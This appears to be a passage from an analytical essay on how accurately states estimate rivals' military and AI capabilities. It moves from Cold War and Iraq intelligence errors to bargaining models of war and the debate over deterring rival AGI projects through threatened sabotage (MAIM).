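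The analysts then made the opposite error and underestimated Soviet forces. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed 51 official forecasts of Soviet strategic forces from the 1960s and found that the actual number had exceeded the top of the forecast range about four times in five. By then analysts could count existing silos very well from satellite images, but they underestimated how many more the Soviet leaders would decide to build.

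### A programme missed and a programme imagined

Good satellites did not reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from the site, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years.

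Western governments badly underestimated the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme for more than fifteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Photographs could show laboratories and fermenters, but not whether they were used for weapons, because vaccine factories have them too.

The best-known overestimate concerned Iraq. In October 2002 American agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that it had probably stocked 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991 and had not rebuilt it. Nearly all the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, known as Curveball, who had made it up. His claims reached analysts in about a hundred separate reports.

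The agencies had also recently underestimated Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than anyone had estimated. Analysts learned not to trust an absence of evidence, and then read Iraq's evasions as proof of hidden weapons. Saddam Hussein was evasive partly because he wanted his neighbours to go on believing he had them.

### The direction of the errors

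Some of these errors can be put into numbers, along with earlier checks on estimates of AI chips.

| Quantity | Main basis of the estimate | Estimate ÷ later figure |
|---|---|---|
| German tanks, June 1941 | Serial numbers | 0.9 |
| German tanks, June 1941 | Agents, prisoners, factory capacity | 5.7 |
| Soviet missile launchers, June 1961 | Capacity and incomplete photographs | 12 to 25 |
| Nvidia chips of the H100's generation | Company accounts | 1.1 |
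| Amazon Trainium2 chips | Thinner company disclosures | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek's chips, January 2025 | Unpublished industry sources | At least 2.5, if the transcript is right |

Analysts were most accurate about mass-produced items that someone recorded one by one. They did much worse, and usually guessed too high, when they reasoned from what a rival could build or would want. The large underestimates were of activities that looked civilian, like Biopreparat's, or that few officials were watching, like DeepSeek's.

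This sample is small and biased. Historians write more about intelligence failures than about estimates that turned out right, and companies choose which of an outsider's mistakes to correct. Anthropic, for example, would have had less reason to announce that the public estimates were too low. So the table can't supply a correction factor, and an agency that halved every estimate of a rival's chips might repeat the underestimates that followed the missile gap. It would do better to record its own forecasts, with ranges and dates, and score them whenever the true figures appear in a company's accounts or a leak.

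## Would better estimates make conflict less likely?

Bad estimates, such as the American judgement about Iraq's weapons, have led governments into serious mistakes. A well-known theory of war partly supports the idea that better estimates of a rival's AI would make conflict less likely.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war is expensive. Two states that agree on how a war would probably end can settle on similar terms in advance and save the cost. Suppose they are dividing $100, or they can fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If both believe they have an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of victory, fighting looks worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can give them both that much.

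Fearon argued that rational leaders often can't resolve such a disagreement by comparing what they know, because each state has private information about its strength and reasons to misstate it. The result can be a war that both would have preferred to avoid. An unreleased model that is very good at hacking would be private information of this kind.

### What an intelligence report is worth

Suppose a state and its rival both want a prize worth 1, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The rival would win with probability 0.7 if its secret AI programme is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. The state thinks a strong programme and a weak one are equally likely. It makes one offer, and the rival either accepts it or fights.

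A strong rival expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.3, so the state has two sensible choices:

- Conceding 0.6 satisfies either kind of rival. It avoids war but leaves the state only 0.4.
- Conceding 0.3 satisfies a weak rival and leaves the state 0.7. A strong rival fights, and the state can then expect only 0.2. The average is 0.45.

Because 0.45 is more than 0.4, the state takes the risk, and war follows half the time. The smaller offer remains the better choice as long as the probability of a strong rival is below 60%.

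Now suppose an intelligence service reports whether the rival is strong, and is right 80% of the time. The state concedes 0.6 after a report of strength and 0.3 after a report of weakness. War follows only when the service mistakes a strong rival for a weak one, so the risk falls to 10%. If the service is right only 55% of the time, its reports don't change the state's offer. Even after a report of strength, the smaller offer is worth 0.425 on average, so the state still makes it.

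The effect also depends on what the state believed before the report. The last column of the table shows the risk of war if the rival is 65% likely to be strong and the state knows this.

| How often the report is right | Risk of war if a strong rival is 50% likely | Risk of war if a strong rival is 65% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 50% | 0% |
| 55% | 50% | 0% |
| 65% | 17.5% | 22.8% |
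| 80% | 10% | 13% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without intelligence, the state in the last column would concede 0.6 and never fight. After a moderately reliable report that the rival is weak, it offers less, which risks war if the report is wrong. But when reports are right 80% of the time, they raise the state's average result from 0.40 to 0.46, so it would choose to use them even though they make war more likely.

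### Other models of intelligence and war

*Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016) reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter written with Thomas Jensen. In their model, the state does not know which of three possible costs a war would have for its rival. A state with better intelligence trusts it more, so it makes a bolder demand when the intelligence is wrong.

The increase in risk can be small. With one set of costs that meets Balsgaard and Jensen's conditions, the risk of war falls from 67% to just under 3% as reports become more accurate, jumps to 4% when accuracy passes 92%, and then falls to zero. In an earlier model by William Reed, more precise information always made war less likely. Balsgaard and Jensen point out that Reed's approach suits comparing crises with different levels of uncertainty, while theirs follows a single crisis as intelligence improves.

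Debs and Monteiro (2014) reached a more encouraging result in *Known Unknowns*, which models a state that might attack to stop its rival from arming in secret. In the cases where such a war can happen, better detection lowers both the risk of war and the share of wars that are mistakes. The rival in this model chooses whether to arm, so a greater chance of being caught can deter it. Detection has no such effect in the worked example above, because the rival's strength is fixed.

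But a rival can respond to better detection by making its capabilities harder to estimate. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that have no secrets at the start and then decide how much to arm. Each has reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has armed, even though this creates a risk of war. Some uncertainty about a rival's AI may therefore remain however much intelligence improves.

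### Accurate estimates that the other side doesn't believe

An accurate estimate may not prevent a war if only one side has it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. According to Fearon, the Japanese estimate rested on much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and better knowledge of Japan's own army. Japan repeatedly offered a compromise, but Russia saw no need to accept one.

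Japan could not correct the Russian estimate. Russian leaders had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. A government with a powerful secret model would face the same problem, because demonstrating the model's hacking capabilities would help the rival defend itself.

Leaders may also dismiss a truthful warning because they expect a bluff. On 18 July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans against Serbia. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon found that this accurate warning had little effect in Berlin.

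### When a clear forecast encourages an attack

Two states can agree exactly on their present and future strength and still go to war. Suppose they are disputing a prize that yields 1 every year, and both value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. The rival is about to finish a much better AI system, so it would win a war this year with probability 0.4, but a war next year or later with probability 0.7.

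If the state attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, the rival can offer it at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the state would probably lose a war, so the rival has to leave it only what it could expect from fighting, which is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the state attacks.

A permanent split of 55% to 45% would leave both sides better off than war. But the rival can't make a credible promise to respect it, because next year it could demand more and the state would have to give in. Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is

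δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, c is the state's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. In the example, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.01.

In this situation, good intelligence can cause the war. The state would attack only if it thought the rival's new system had more than about a 19% chance of working. If its intelligence agency correctly raised that estimate from 10% to 90%, the two sides could no longer settle a dispute that they could have settled before.

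*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI that far exceeds human abilities. It argues that states' inability to make credible promises is the larger risk. Because the United States has more compute, China has more reason to fear a growing American lead than the reverse, although American discussions usually treat China as the rival that might suddenly pull ahead.

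Better estimates could still help if the rising state is willing to limit its own growth. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its growth, or to transfer some of the sources of its strength, to avoid attack. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, would reassure a rival only if the rival could check that the state was complying.

Detailed intelligence can also make attacking first more attractive, because a state that knows where its rival's data centres are can target them. Suppose whichever state attacks first has a 65% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. Each would then accept peace only if it got at least 0.55, so the prize is too small to satisfy both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have caused many wars on their own, but thinks smaller ones make other disputes harder to settle.

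### How much would an AI lead be worth?

The case for a preventive attack depends on how much power AI would give the rival, which is harder to estimate than how many chips the rival has. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on the dangers of competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and security.

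In an essay in the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear deterrence. A country could not test a perfect first strike or a perfect missile defence under real conditions, and its opponent could respond with decoys, new delivery systems and computers cut off from outside networks. If Fearon is right, even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival has much less reason to attack first.

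Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it feared a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if that was technically impossible. An accurate assessment of what a new model can't do could prevent such an attack if leaders trusted it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a kind of deterrence based on the threat of preventive attack. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain an overwhelming advantage by building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would expect this and hold back. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*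 describes the possible means of sabotage as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

Such a threat works only if rivals can see the project in time. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will know how fast their competitors are advancing and recognise the critical threshold before anyone crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Outsiders could not measure the months of faster pretraining at OpenAI, which supports this criticism.

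Barnett and Scher point out that the proposal also needs laboratory security to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for foreign governments to follow the work and disrupt it. They also ask whether sabotage would work repeatedly, and whether slow-moving governments could develop the methods in time.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the red lines are unclear, that sabotage may not stop progress, and that the enormous stakes make deterrence unstable. A simple calculation shows why the stakes matter. If success would gain a state G and sabotage would cost it L, it gives up the project only when

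probability of detection and successful sabotage > G ÷ (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 5, a probability of 67% is enough. If the state thinks superintelligence is worth 100, the probability has to be above 95%.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a state watches ten large foreign projects and, for each one, has an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that it has crossed the line. The state then has about a 40% chance of making at least one such mistake in a year, and it might attack as a result.

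Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. MIRI accepts that states can't be expected to do nothing. This is a good reason to prepare for attempted sabotage, but it doesn't make rival projects easier to observe. Covert sabotage also makes retaliation difficult. Mueller notes that a victim may not know who attacked it, and in AI it may not even know that it was attacked, since large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons.

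### American plans for a Chinese lead

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers how the United States might respond if China came close to AGI first. He recommends that American officials rehearse the decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including when and how they would do it. If China succeeds anyway, he wants the United States to be ready to reverse-engineer or steal the technology. He also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the most important performance thresholds, as well as talks with China that include AGI.

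Press coverage concentrated on the most extreme options. A *South China Morning Post* story quoted in ludditus's *Quick Luddite Notes* said American agencies should prepare for scenarios involving military strikes on Chinese data centres. According to the story, Stokes wanted them to start working out what intelligence would justify such actions. It is sensible to settle that question before a crisis, when there is time to question the evidence.

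Stokes writes that AGI is not yet the central goal of China's AI community, and that building it would not automatically make either country dominant, because the winner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. He divides the competition into four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it, but warns that they may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. In that case, a plan to intervene just before China built AGI would depend on a guess about the timing.

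*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which American participants were told that intelligence agencies had reported a Chinese plan to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true and how long any advantage would last. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, including some that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Others emphasised the risks of AI to humanity and were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. They disagreed about how to respond even though they had all received the same intelligence report. These were discussions of an imaginary crisis, so they are weak evidence of what a president would do.
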